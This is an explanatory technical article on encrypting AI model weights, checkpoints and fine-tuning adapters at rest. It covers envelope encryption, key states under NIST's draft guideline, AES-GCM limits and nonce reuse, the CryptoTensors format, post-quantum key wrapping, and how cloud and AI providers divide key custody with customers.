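# Encrypting model weights and checkpoints: who holds the keys, how they are rotated and revoked, and what happens to them when a model is retired

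## Model files, keys and the basic terms

When a trained AI model is not running, it is a set of files in storage. The most important files hold the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights, the accompanying code and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. Developers and cloud companies therefore encrypt the files, using a cryptographic key (a short secret value) to transform the contents so that nobody can read them without the key. Engineers call this encryption at rest. Encryption in transit covers data crossing a network, and encryption in use covers data that a processor is working on.

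Encryption at rest protects a model only when someone obtains the stored bytes but not the key. The bytes may leave on a stolen disk, through a storage account that an administrator opened to the internet by mistake, or with an employee who can copy files but has no permission to use the key. Encryption at rest does not stop attackers who never touch the files. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe attackers who send a model large numbers of queries and train a cheaper copy on its answers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), encryption protects data even when an attacker has compromised the system that processes it. This overstates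 the protection from encryption at rest, because an intruder on a server that is allowed to use the key can in effect use it too. The NSA also recommends encrypting data in transit and during computation.

### The files a model leaves behind

The final weights are the obvious target for theft. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Guo and Tomlinson class AI models as high-value intellectual property and warn that employees, contractors or administrators could abuse their access to steal them. Weights can also be sensitive because they may contain personal or confidential material memorised from the training data. A developer may find it hard to prove that they don't, since nobody can easily read off what a neural network has stored.

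During training, developers save many checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which training can resume. They need them because a large run takes weeks or months, and one failed machine can halt all of it. In the biggest data centres, hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. Checkpoints often include the optimiser state, the running record that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to move each weight. The widely used Adam optimiser keeps two extra four-byte numbers per weight, which adds 560 gigabytes to the 140 in the example above. A thief with a late checkpoint has something close to the finished model, and the optimiser state makes it easier to continue training. An intermediate checkpoint may also predate the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so it could be more hazardous if stolen than the released version.

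Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular use, often leaves the original weights unchanged and produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method, the adapter holds two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, for each large weight matrix *W* that it modifies. The fine-tuned model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns and the thin matrices have an inner dimension of 16, the adapter needs about 262,000 numbers, compared with 67 million in *W*. Because *BA* is only a correction to *W*, the adapter is useless without the base model it was trained on. But many base models are free to download, and a thief who can get the right one may be able to use a stolen adapter to obtain whatever a company paid to add through fine-tuning.

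The data behind the adapter is often even more sensitive, because it may consist of medical records, customer correspondence or source code in readable form. Privacy law can apply to it directly; Guo and Tomlinson name the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the US rules on patient confidentiality. Even a single fine-tuning job spreads this material over several files, and anyone who later wants to delete the customer's data has to account for all of them. For one kind of job on Amazon's SageMaker service, AWS's *Encryption at rest for multi-turn reinforcement learning* lists the customer's input data, the LoRA adapter, resumable checkpoints, "trajectory data" (records of the model's attempts at its tasks) and experiment logs.

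*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that the most widely used security standards were not written with AI training in mind and do not yet define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data. A company could presumably meet such a standard while barely protecting its old checkpoints, even if it guarded its released weights closely.

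### Encryption and the two layers of keys

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. It is the normal choice for large files because it is fast. The usual algorithm is AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), whose keys are at most 256 bits, or 32 bytes, long. An organization that encrypts 140 gigabytes of weights with a 32-byte key then only has to keep the key secret, but if it loses the key, it can no longer decrypt the weights.

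Asymmetric encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone may have the public key and encrypt with it, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Asymmetric encryption is too slow for whole weight files, so engineers use it for small items, mainly to send a symmetric key to someone with whom they don't yet share a secret. Large quantum computers would break the asymmetric algorithms now in common use. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing them. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the two main families, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, become "deprecated" at every approved key size after 2030, which means they are still permitted but carry some risk.

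Encryption alone hides data but does not necessarily reveal whether anyone has altered it. Authenticated encryption does both by attaching a short tag that only a holder of the key can compute. Decryption fails if the data and the tag no longer match. This matters for weights because changing the numbers can change the model's behaviour. XTS-AES, a common method for encrypting whole disks, attaches no tag, so a block that someone has tampered with still decrypts, but to different numbers. It should therefore be relied on only for confidentiality, the purpose for which the draft revision of its standard, announced in NIST's *News & Updates* in September 2026, approves it on storage devices.

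Large systems use keys in two layers. A data key encrypts a file or part of one, and a wrapping key encrypts data keys. Many providers call these the data encryption key (DEK) and the key encryption key (KEK). In envelope encryption, a file is stored beside its own data key, which is encrypted under a wrapping key. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), the draft of NIST's main guideline on the subject, defines key wrapping as protecting both the confidentiality and the integrity of a key, so a wrapped key comes with a check against tampering.

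### Where the wrapping keys live

A key management service, or KMS, stores wrapping keys and uses them on request. To open an encrypted file, a program sends the wrapped data key to the KMS, which checks the caller's permission, decrypts the data key and returns it. The program then decrypts the file. The wrapping key stays inside the service, which logs each use. In the SageMaker jobs described above, every read or write of an encrypted file makes a separate call to the KMS, and the log entry includes the job's identifier, so an auditor can see which job opened which data. A SageMaker customer can use the default key, which AWS owns, or specify a customer-managed key, and this choice determines who can later cut off access.

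A KMS often relies on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and performs operations with them. Its sensors monitor voltage and temperature for changes that might indicate an attack, and the device erases its secrets if it detects one. How far a buyer can trust this protection depends on the device's certification under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard with four levels. Level 1 requires no physical protection beyond production-grade parts. Level 2 adds features that show evidence of tampering, such as seals. Level 3 adds mechanisms with a high probability of detecting and responding to physical intrusion, and secret keys may enter or leave the module only in encrypted form, over a trusted channel or split into shares. A level 4 module must immediately erase its unencrypted secrets if anyone penetrates the casing from any direction.

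In April 2024 the NSA and six partner agencies published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by others. It advises them to encrypt model weights, outputs and logs at rest and to keep the keys in an HSM.

### The states of a key

Barker and Barker describe five states that a key may pass through, and the system must record each move between them.

| State | May it encrypt new data? | May it decrypt existing data? | Possible next states |
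|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | No | No | Active, compromised, destroyed |
| Active | Yes, unless set to decrypt only | Yes, unless set to encrypt only | Suspended, compromised, destroyed |
| Suspended | No | Sometimes, if encrypted before the suspension | Active, compromised, destroyed |
| Compromised | No | Sometimes, under tight control | Destroyed |
| Destroyed | No | No | None |

In the pre-activation state, the key exists but nobody has authorised its use, except to confirm that a party holds it. An active key may be authorised for only some operations. A symmetric data key has one period in which it may encrypt and another, which can last longer, in which it may decrypt, so the key to an archived weight file can remain active years after it last encrypted anything. A key can also be suspended temporarily, typically when the owner suspects a leak and wants time to investigate before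 revoking and replacing it. If the suspicion proves unfounded, the key becomes active again.

A compromised key is one that an unauthorised party has obtained or may have obtained. Decrypting with it can still be legitimate, since the owner may have no other way to recover the data, but Barker and Barker allow this only under highly controlled conditions and when the users of the data understand the risk. Their draft permits continued decryption with a compromised data key, but requires the symmetric key that wraps stored keys, the kind that matters most here, to go to the destroyed state immediately. Read literally, this rule would make an operator who suspected a leak destroy the wrapping key at once, and with it the only means of opening any data key not yet wrapped under another key. This may be a drafting slip, because the asymmetric counterpart, a private key for unwrapping stored keys,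 may stay in use for decryption. In any case, an operator would be wise to move the data keys to a new wrapping key before destroying the old one.

A key in the destroyed state no longer exists, though its name, type and history may remain on record for audit. Barker and Barker consider a key destroyed only when nobody can recover any information about its value from any copy, by physical or electronic means.

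The draft is Revision 6 of Part 1 of the guideline, known as SP 800-57. NIST took comments on it until 5 February 2026 and had announced no final version by 22 October 2026. *Key Management*, NIST's list of its publications in the field, shows Revision 6 as a draft and Revision 5, from May 2020, as final. The consultancy Encryption Consulting (2020) was still telling readers to follow Revision 5 when it updated its guide in August 2026. Revision 5 has a further state, "deactivated", for a key that has stopped encrypting but may still decrypt. The draft drops this state, but readers will still find the word in documents that follow Revision 5.

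### Deprecated, retired, revoked, destroyed

Deprecation is a provider's notice that it will withdraw a model. Retirement is the point at which the provider stops serving the model, whether or not it keeps the weights. Revocation withdraws permission to use a key, and the owner can reverse it as long as the key exists. Destruction permanently removes the key.

People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest, particularly "revocation". Barker and Barker define it as a notice to everyone concerned that a key should leave service early, but they also remark that one could in theory revoke a symmetric key by deleting it from the server, which treats revocation and destruction as the same act. Elsewhere they distinguish the two, as when an owner revokes a key for new documents but keeps it to check old ones. Their scheme also never lets a compromised key become active again. If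 an administrator withdraws permission on Monday and restores it on Tuesday, that is closer to what they call suspension. Access can also end routinely without the key being destroyed. When an AWS SageMaker job of the kind described above finishes, the service gives up the grants that let it use the customer's key, and both the key and the encrypted files remain.

Suppose a provider has four models, each with its own wrapping key.

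- The provider announces that it will withdraw model A in six months. Model A is deprecated. Customers go on using it and its key stays active.
- A serious fault leads the provider to take model B offline overnight, without notice and for good. Model B is retired but was never deprecated. Its weights are still in storage, and an engineer with permission can decrypt them the next morning.
- The security team suspects that someone has stolen a password, and withdraws all permission to use model C's key while it investigates. The key is revoked. Servers that have already loaded the weights keep answering customers, though a server that restarts cannot load them again until the team restores permission.
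- Engineers wrap model D's data keys under a new wrapping key and destroy the old one. A key is gone for good, and customers notice nothing. But if the engineers overlooked an early checkpoint whose data key existed only under the old wrapping key, nobody will ever read that checkpoint again.

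## How a weight file is encrypted

The program that saves a model encrypts the weight file with a data key and uses a key management service only to protect that key. Weight files are too large for the service to encrypt directly. AWS's service, for example, accepts at most 4 KB of data per encryption request, and the largest models run to terabytes.

### Writing and reading the file

To write a file:

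1. The program obtains a new random 256-bit data key.
2. It encrypts the file under the data key with AES-256-GCM, an authenticated form of AES. This produces a ciphertext (the encrypted contents) of the same length as the original, and a short tag.
3. The KMS encrypts the data key under the wrapping key.
4. The program stores the wrapped data key and the tag beside the encrypted file.
5. It erases the plaintext data key from memory.

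Let *P* be the contents of the file, *D* the data key and *K* the wrapping key. *N* is a nonce, a number that the program uses only once with a given key. *A* is metadata that needs protection against tampering but not secrecy, such as the model's version. The ciphertext *C* and the tag *T* are

(*C*, *T*) = AES-GCM(*D*, *N*, *A*, *P*)

and the wrapped key is

*W* = Wrap(*K*, *B*, *D*)

where *B* is metadata attached to the key. To read the file, the program sends *W* and *B* to the KMS and gets back *D*. The program recomputes the tag from the ciphertext. If it matches *T*, the program gets *P*. Otherwise it gets an error and no data. Either way it then erases *D* again.

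Providers differ in who creates the data key. AWS's *GenerateDataKey* command combines steps 1 and 3, so the KMS returns the data key in both plaintext and wrapped form. For customers who bring their own wrapping key, OpenAI generates the data key itself and has the customer's KMS wrap it. Fireworks AI, a company that fine-tunes and hosts models, does the same. In each case, the program doing the encryption holds the plaintext key for a while, and the cryptography doesn't force it to carry out step 5. A program that kept a copy of the key could decrypt the file later without calling the KMS or leaving an entry in the KMS's log.

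### The counter, the tag and the 64 GiB limit

AES alone scrambles a single block of 16 bytes. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, specifies how GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) extends it to long data by encrypting a counter. For block number *i* of the file, the program encrypts the nonce followed by the number *i* + 1. It uses the result as a mask and combines it with the block by exclusive-or (⊕), which flips each bit of the block where the mask has a 1:

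*C*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ⊕ AES(*D*, *N* ∥ *i* + 1)

For the tag, the program encrypts a block of zeros to get a secret value *H*, the hash subkey. It treats the metadata, the ciphertext and their lengths as a series of blocks *X*₁ to *X*ₘ and computes

*G* = *X*₁·*H*ᵐ ⊕ *X*₂·*H*ᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ *X*ₘ·*H*

*T* = *G* ⊕ AES(*D*, *N* ∥ 1)

with the multiplications in a finite field of 2¹²⁸ elements. Someone who alters the ciphertext or the metadata but doesn't know *H* has almost no chance of producing a tag that matches.

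The nonce normally takes up 96 of the block's 128 bits, leaving 32 for the counter. The tag uses counter value 1, and 0 goes unused, so one encryption call can cover at most 2³² − 2 blocks, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. Past that point, the counter would wrap around and masks would repeat. AWS correctly gives the limit as 68.72 GB, but also writes it as 2³² − 2 bytes when it should be blocks.

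### Splitting 2 TB and 14 TB

A model with 1 trillion weights fills 2 TB at two bytes per weight. In a checkpoint, Adam's two extra numbers add eight bytes per weight. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts another four for a full-precision master copy of the weight, which training needs because two-byte numbers are too coarse to accumulate small updates. These 12 extra bytes per weight bring the checkpoint to 14 TB. *LLMTailor* (2026) likewise reports that a checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the two-byte model.

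The weights are 29.1 times GCM's limit and the checkpoint is 203.7 times the limit, so the program must split the weights into at least 30 segments and the checkpoint into at least 204. Each segment needs its own nonce and tag, which together take up 28 bytes in AWS's encryption library.

| Segment size | Segments in 2 TB | Segments in 14 TB | Nonces and tags for 14 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCM maximum | 30 | 204 | 5.7 KB |
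| 64 MiB | 29,803 | 208,617 | 5.8 MB |
| 4 KiB | 488 million | 3.4 billion | 96 GB |

The largest segments are awkward to use because the tag depends on every block. A program that checks a segment before using any of it has to process up to 64 GiB first, and one damaged bit makes the whole segment fail. Dworkin also warns against very long messages, because an attacker's chance of forging a tag grows with the number of blocks. That chance is about *n*/2ᵗ for *n* blocks and a *t*-bit tag, or 2⁻⁹⁶ for a full segment and a 128-bit tag, so the objection is mostly theoretical here. AWS's library uses much smaller segments, 4 KiB by default, and allows up to 2³² of them per file, or 17.6 TB. The 14 TB checkpoint would fit, but encryption would add 96 GB. Segments in the tens of megabytes look sensible for weights.

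A checkpoint is usually already split into parts, called shards, because thousands of processors share the training and each saves its own part. In MLPerf Storage, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, 1,024 processes write a 15 TB checkpoint for a model of 1 trillion weights. Each process writes about 15 GB, less than a quarter of GCM's limit.

### Why a nonce must never repeat

A program that encrypts two segments with the same data key and the same nonce gives both the same mask. Anyone holding the two ciphertexts can cancel it:

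*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

With two successive checkpoints of one model, this would show which weights had changed since the last save. Someone who already had one checkpoint could calculate the other in full.

Repetition weakens the tag even more. Dworkin warns that a single repetition will probably let an attacker work out *H*, which depends only on the data key, and then compute valid tags for altered ciphertext. An attacker who also knows what part of the file contains can choose what that part will decrypt to. An attacker could plausibly know this if a company fine-tuned only a few layers of a freely available model. They could then replace the unchanged layers with their own weights, and the program that loads the file would report no error.

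Dworkin requires the chance of a repeated nonce to stay below one in 2³² over the life of a key. To meet this requirement, the program can either build each nonce from a device identifier and a counter, or draw nonces at random and stop after 2³² encryptions. Encrypting a few hundred segments, or even a few hundred thousand, is far below that limit, but it is a problem for systems that encrypt huge numbers of small items. In its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025), NIST asks whether to approve variants of GCM with higher limits. The options include a cipher with 256-bit blocks and a standard way of deriving a fresh key for each encryption.

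AWS's KMS already takes the second course when it encrypts small items such as data keys. It draws a random 128-bit value *R*, derives a one-time key from the wrapping key, and encrypts under that:

*K*′ = HMAC-SHA256(*K*, context ∥ *R*)

HMAC-SHA256 is a keyed hash function whose output looks random to anyone without *K*. The service returns *R* with the result, so it can derive *K*′ again when someone asks it to decrypt.

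For checkpoints, the more likely accident is a counter that restarts. If 1,024 processes share a data key and each numbers its segments from 1, every nonce occurs 1,024 times. Nonces also repeat if one key is used for a whole training run and the program starts again from 1 after a crash. Using a new data key for each shard of each checkpoint avoids both problems. AWS's library uses the segment's number as the nonce, which is safe because it also derives a new encryption key for each file. When several machines encrypt under one key and cannot guarantee unique nonces, the IRTF, a research body for internet protocols, suggests AES-GCM-SIV, a variant of GCM that tolerates repeated nonces much better. It decrypts within 5% of GCM's speed but encrypts at only about two-thirds of it, because encryption has to go over the data twice.

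### Keeping segments and versions in their places

A valid tag shows that nobody has altered a segment since someone with the key encrypted it, but the segment could still be in the wrong place. If a program stores each segment with its nonce and tag, an attacker who can write to the storage could swap segments 17 and 18 along with their nonces and tags. The segments would decrypt without error, and the model would have weights in the wrong layers.

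The metadata *A* prevents this. For every segment, AWS's library authenticates an identifier for the whole file, the segment's number, its length, and a marker showing whether it is the last. The reading program supplies the values it expects. A segment from another position has the wrong number, one from another file has the wrong identifier, and a truncated file has no final marker.

Metadata on the wrapped key does the same job for whole models. AWS's *Encryption context* describes a set of labels that a caller gives when wrapping a key and must repeat exactly to unwrap it. Suppose a developer labels one key "version 3" and another "version 4", and an attacker overwrites the version 4 file with the old version 3 file and its wrapped key, perhaps because version 3 is easier to misuse. A server that asks the KMS to unwrap the key using the label "version 4" will get an error. This works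 only if the server gets the label from somewhere other than the file. If it reads the label from the attacker's copy, the label will match and the KMS will unwrap the key. AWS suggests storing only part of the label with the file and reconstructing the rest from, say, the file's location.

The labels can also limit permissions, so that an evaluation team's account can unwrap only the keys for models it is meant to test. But they appear unencrypted in the logs, so they are a poor place for the code name of an unreleased model. Other cloud services have similar features. According to the RSA Conference, Google's KMS requires the same metadata for decryption but does not keep a copy, so the application must store it.

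### One data key for how much?

A developer can use one data key for everything belonging to a model, one for each checkpoint, or one for each tensor. A tensor is an array of numbers within the model, typically one weight matrix. For example, a training run might keep 100 checkpoints of a model with 700 weight tensors, with three more tensors of optimiser state for each weight tensor.

| Data keys | Number | One leaked data key opens | Main difficulty |
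|---|---|---|---|
| One per model | 1 | All 100 checkpoints | Nonces must stay unique for months across every machine |
| One per checkpoint | 100 | One checkpoint | Processes that share a key must divide the nonces among them |
| One per tensor | 280,000 | One tensor | Many wrapped keys to store and open |

A separate key for each checkpoint is a natural choice. Fireworks AI does something close to this, creating a key for each dataset, job or checkpoint. One key per model is hard to defend because it saves only a trivial amount of storage, makes the nonce accidents described above possible, and requires that key to be in memory in plaintext somewhere at every save. The choice also determines how selectively an owner can later delete data by destroying keys.

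Smaller units help only when data keys leak one at a time. A thief who gains permission to use the wrapping key can decrypt every data key under it, whether there are 100 or 280,000.

Wrapping many data keys can require an inconvenient number of calls to the KMS. MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 16,000 accelerators (the processors that do the training) should save about 155 checkpoints a day. If each of 1,024 processes had the KMS wrap its own data key for each checkpoint, that would be nearly 159,000 calls a day, not counting calls to read the checkpoints back. A developer who wants many data keys can reduce the number of calls by having the program wrap them under a checkpoint key, so that the KMS wraps only the checkpoint key.

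AWS's library can also encrypt copies of one data key under different wrapping keys and store them all with the file. This guards against the loss of a wrapping key, but any one copy is enough to open the file, so an owner who wants to cut off access has to deal with every copy.

### CryptoTensors, a format with a key for every tensor

In *CryptoTensors*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) built and tested a file format that gives each tensor its own data key. It extends Safetensors, a popular format for publishing models. A Safetensors file starts with a readable header that lists every tensor's name, shape, number type and position, followed by the numbers themselves. A program can read the header and then load only the tensors it needs. Encrypting the whole file as one piece would prevent this.

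CryptoTensors leaves the layout unchanged. Each encrypted tensor takes up the same space as the original, and the header stores the nonces, tags, wrapped data keys, access rules, directions for finding the keys, and a digital signature over the header. To load a model, a program checks the signature and the rules that apply on its own machine. It then sends the header and measurements of the machine to a key broker, a server that decides whether to release keys. The broker checks the signature and its own rules, and if both checks pass, it returns the master key that wraps the data keys. The program decrypts each tensor when it first needs it.

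Unlike in an ordinary KMS, the wrapping key leaves the broker. A user who keeps a copy can open every tensor in the file, even if the broker later denies access, along with any other file that the developer protected with the same master key. The separate data keys therefore add little protection against a licensed user. They aren't needed for loading one tensor at a time either, since a nonce and tag for each tensor would be enough. The rules checked on the user's own machine are weaker still, because someone who controls the machine can modify the program that checks them. Zhu and colleagues assume a trustworthy broker and an attacker who has the file but no keys, and the design looks sound against that attacker.

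The readable header also reveals how many layers a model has and how wide they are, because it lists tensor names and shapes. Zhu and colleagues treat these as non-sensitive, but companies that keep their architectures secret may disagree.

To measure the overhead, they ran six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on a server with 512 GB of memory and compared fully encrypted files with ordinary Safetensors files. Transformers and vLLM, in the table, are widely used programs for running models.

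| Qwen3 with 32 billion weights | Safetensors | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the file (PyTorch) | 76.9 s | 150.4 s |
| Loading in Transformers | 21.2 s | 107.7 s |
| Loading in vLLM | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |
| Speed in vLLM, tokens per second | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| Added file size | – | 178 KB |

Encryption made almost no difference once a model was running, because the program had already decrypted the weights. For loading in vLLM, Zhu and colleagues report an average slowdown of about eight times, but their own measurements for the six models range from 6 to 20 times. Saving took roughly 60% longer on average and used about 50% more memory at its peak.

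Very little of this extra loading time comes from cryptography. Loading one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055. Most of the rest was spent copying the encrypted data and converting the result into a Python object, and better code could reduce both. The comparison also makes unencrypted files look faster than they would be if read from disk. In one test the program loaded more than 60 GB in 1.6 seconds, far faster than the server's hard disk could have delivered it, so the data was almost certainly in memory already. A server that fetches weights over a network would take longer to load either kind of file, so decryption would account for a smaller share of the time.

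At their measured rate of 300 MiB in 0.055 seconds, decrypting the larger example's 2 TB would take roughly six minutes in a single stream, or 12 seconds in 30 parallel streams. Encryption was slightly faster, so one process could encrypt its 15 GB shard of a checkpoint in a little over two seconds. MLCommons calculates that a cluster of 16,000 accelerators can pause for up to 28 seconds per checkpoint, much longer than encryption would take. With 100,000 accelerators the limit falls to 4.4 seconds, and encryption would take half of that. Training need not stop for encryption, though. Han and colleagues' system sends full checkpoints to remote storage in the background and keeps its more frequent, partial ones in the training machines' memory, where encryption at rest does not apply.

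CryptoTensors also lets a developer encrypt only some tensors. Encrypting a random 10% of the tensors in an 8-billion-weight model made it take about 5% longer to save. Zhu and colleagues suggest that encrypting just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts gives strong confidentiality, but they measured only time and memory. How much a thief could do with the other 90% is unknown. If the model was derived from a public one, the thief could try replacing the encrypted tensors with the public ones.

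### Wrapping keys with a public key

A program can instead wrap the data key with a public key, which cannot unwrap it. A training cluster could then save checkpoints without permission to read old ones. An intruder could copy whatever was in memory during the break-in, but could not open checkpoints saved earlier.

The usual algorithm for a wrapping key is RSA. OpenAI requires an RSA key from customers who protect their content at OpenAI with a wrapping key kept in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Elliptic-curve keys don't work because they cannot encrypt a data key directly. For wrapping keys kept in Oracle's cloud, OpenAI asks for a symmetric AES-256 key instead.

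Asymmetric wrapping has practical drawbacks. On AWS, the command for generating data keys and the labels that tie a wrapped key to a model version both work only with symmetric wrapping keys. AWS's *Implementation* says that asymmetric keys naturally separate roles, but notes that AWS's KMS cannot rotate them. A developer who runs both the cluster and the KMS can achieve much the same separation through permissions, by allowing the cluster's account to request encryption but not decryption.

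ML-KEM, one of NIST's new algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, works differently. Nobody can use it to encrypt a data key that already exists. The writing program runs a step called encapsulation on the public key, which produces a random secret *S* and a capsule *E*. It wraps the data key with *S* by ordinary symmetric encryption, stores *E* and the wrapped key beside the file, and erases *S*:

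(*E*, *S*) = Encapsulate(public key)

*W* = Wrap(*S*, *B*, *D*)

The holder of the private key recovers *S* from *E* and then unwraps *D*. In their draft guideline, Barker and Barker list encapsulation key pairs as a type of key for protecting stored keys, separate from symmetric wrapping keys and from key pairs that encrypt keys directly, as in RSA.

Asymmetric keys can also be used to prove where a file came from. A GCM tag cannot do this, because anyone who can decrypt the file can also compute a valid tag. With a digital signature, the developer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. CryptoTensors can sign its header with Ed25519, a common signature algorithm. The program uses the header to find the public key, so it must confirm independently that the key belongs to the developer. Otherwise, a forger could sign with their own key and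 point the header to it.

A subtler weakness is that the signature covers the tensors only through their GCM tags. A user with the data key can calculate *H*, change a tensor, and then adjust one 16-byte block so that *G*, and therefore the tag, stays the same. The signature would still be valid. Signing a cryptographic hash of the encrypted tensors, such as SHA-256, would prevent this, because even someone with all the keys cannot feasibly find other data with the same hash.

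### What a quantum computer would change

RSA depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. On a large, reliable quantum computer, Shor's algorithm could find them in a time that grows only modestly with the length of the number, so longer RSA keys hardly help. An attacker with such a computer could calculate the private key from the public key and unwrap every data key wrapped with that public key.

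Nobody knows a comparable shortcut against AES. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, reduces a search through 2²⁵⁶ keys to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which have to run largely one after another. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 10²² years. So a file encrypted with AES-256 should stay unreadable if its data key is wrapped with another AES-256 key. If the data key is wrapped with RSA instead, the strength of AES doesn't matter, because the attacker doesn't have to search for the AES key.

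Envelope encryption makes this worse by keeping the wrapped key next to the file. A thief who copies the storage today gets both and can wait for a quantum computer that can break RSA. If the owner later re-wraps the data key under a quantum-resistant algorithm and destroys the RSA key, this protects the owner's copy but not the thief's, which still includes the old wrapped key. NIST's plan to deprecate RSA after 2030 won't protect files that have already leaked.

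How much this matters depends on how long the contents stay sensitive. The commercial value of a model's weights may fade within a few years, as better models appear. Medical records in a fine-tuning dataset, and any personal data a model has memorised, can stay sensitive for a person's lifetime. For files a company means to keep for decades, symmetric wrapping inside a KMS is the simplest safe choice, but ML-KEM is better where writers need a public key. The connection that carries the data key between the KMS and the program also needs quantum-resistant protection, because an eavesdropper could record the traffic and decrypt it later.

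Signatures are less urgent because no one can use a quantum computer to forge an RSA or Ed25519 signature until a machine capable of it exists, and a forgery discloses nothing. The owner of an archive can wait and then re-sign the files with one of the quantum-resistant signature algorithms that Barker and Barker's draft now includes, as long as they do so before anyone can forge the old signatures.

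## Who holds the key

A wrapping key can be used to decrypt every file whose data key it protects, so the owner of a fine-tuned model needs to know who can use the key, who can stop them, and what happens if it is lost. Providers offer several arrangements with overlapping names.

### Five custody arrangements

By default, a provider encrypts customers' files with a key the provider owns. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running and fine-tuning models, customers cannot view, manage or use these keys, or audit their use, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. Customers don't have to set up or pay for the keys, but AWS alone decides who may decrypt the files.

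A customer-managed key is in the customer's account with a cloud company, and the customer sets the rules for its use. The cloud company's hardware security modules still generate and hold the key material. AWS's *External key stores* states that AWS is responsible for keeping this material secure and durable, though a customer who deletes the key loses the data encrypted with it. The AI provider can decrypt the data as long as the customer's rules allow it.

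Bring-your-own-key, in the strict sense, means generating key material elsewhere and importing it into the cloud KMS. Microsoft allows this in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The customer can keep the original key as a backup, but destroying it doesn't prevent decryption, because the cloud service has a working copy. Many providers use the term more loosely. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* treats it as a synonym for customer-managed keys, and OpenAI uses it for any wrapping key that a customer keeps in an outside KMS.

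Double key encryption puts one wrapping inside another. If *K*₁ is the provider's key, *K*₂ the customer's and *D* the data key, the wrapped key (leaving out metadata) is

*W* = Wrap(*K*₂, Wrap(*K*₁, *D*))

Opening *W* requires both keys, and whoever removes the inner layer gets *D*. In the formula, that is the provider. If the layers were reversed, the customer would get *D* and the provider would never see the data, but then the provider couldn't use it to train or run a model.

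With hold-your-own-key, the wrapping key stays in a key manager that the customer runs outside the cloud. AWS's KMS sends each request to proxy software that the customer supplies, and the proxy passes it to the key manager. AWS cannot create, view or delete the external key, and the customer can apply its own rules to every request. OpenAI's customers can similarly have their cloud KMS forward OpenAI's requests to an outside key store.

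AWS combines hold-your-own-key with double encryption and notes that neither side can decrypt alone. When the customer's key manager responds to a request, the AWS service gets the plaintext data key. The customer can block AWS's access by refusing these requests, but it cannot decrypt anything outside AWS, even with the external key.

That veto risks locking everyone out. If the customer loses the external key, the data can't be recovered. If the key manager goes offline, AWS can't decrypt anything more until it returns, except where a service has briefly kept a data key in memory. AWS recommends a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less, and thinks that for most customers the added risk of delays and outages outweighs the security benefit. AWS may prefer customers to keep their keys with it, but the warning is reasonable, because a company that serves a fine-tuned model around the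 clock would have to keep its key manager running all that time.

| Arrangement | Who can decrypt | Who can revoke | Who must keep the key from being lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-owned key | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Customer-managed key in a cloud KMS | Provider, while the customer permits it | Customer | Cloud company, unless the customer deletes the key |
| Bring-your-own-key (imported) | Provider, while the customer permits it | Customer | Cloud company for its copy, customer for the original |
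| Double key encryption | Whoever removes the inner layer, with the other's help | Either party | Both, since losing either key is fatal |
| Hold-your-own-key | Provider, while the customer's key manager answers | Customer | Customer |

The owner of the data bears the loss, no matter who was responsible for the key. A contract may provide for compensation, but it cannot restore a fine-tuned model.

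### What a customer's key covers

A customer-managed key protects only the types of file that the provider encrypts with it. In July 2026, Fireworks AI encrypted datasets and intermediate checkpoints under a customer's key, but not the final weights. It offered this only for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and only with keys in AWS's KMS. By late August, Fireworks' *Customer-Managed Encryption Keys (CMEK)* had added Google's and Microsoft's key services and two more training methods, though only for LoRA adapters. It still listed encryption of the final weights as "coming soon". A Fireworks customer who withdraws the key therefore makes the adapter's intermediate checkpoints unreadable, but not its final weights.

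This gap matters because, as AWS warns, fine-tuned models can repeat some of their training data in their answers. AWS advises customers who trained on confidential data by mistake to delete the model, filter the data and train again. Final weights may therefore need as much protection as the dataset, but at Fireworks the customer's key protects only the dataset.

Anthropic's customer-managed encryption keys are for what users type and upload, and Anthropic does not list model weights among the protected data. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* gives chats, projects and files as examples. In June 2026, *Customer-managed encryption keys* listed message content, attachments, tool settings and backups as covered. It excluded caches, data that expires within 24 hours, and audit logs, which customers may need for compliance even after they revoke a key. By late November,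 Anthropic had replaced this list with separate ones for its different products. A customer's key protects only data written after it takes effect, and older data stays under Anthropic's key.

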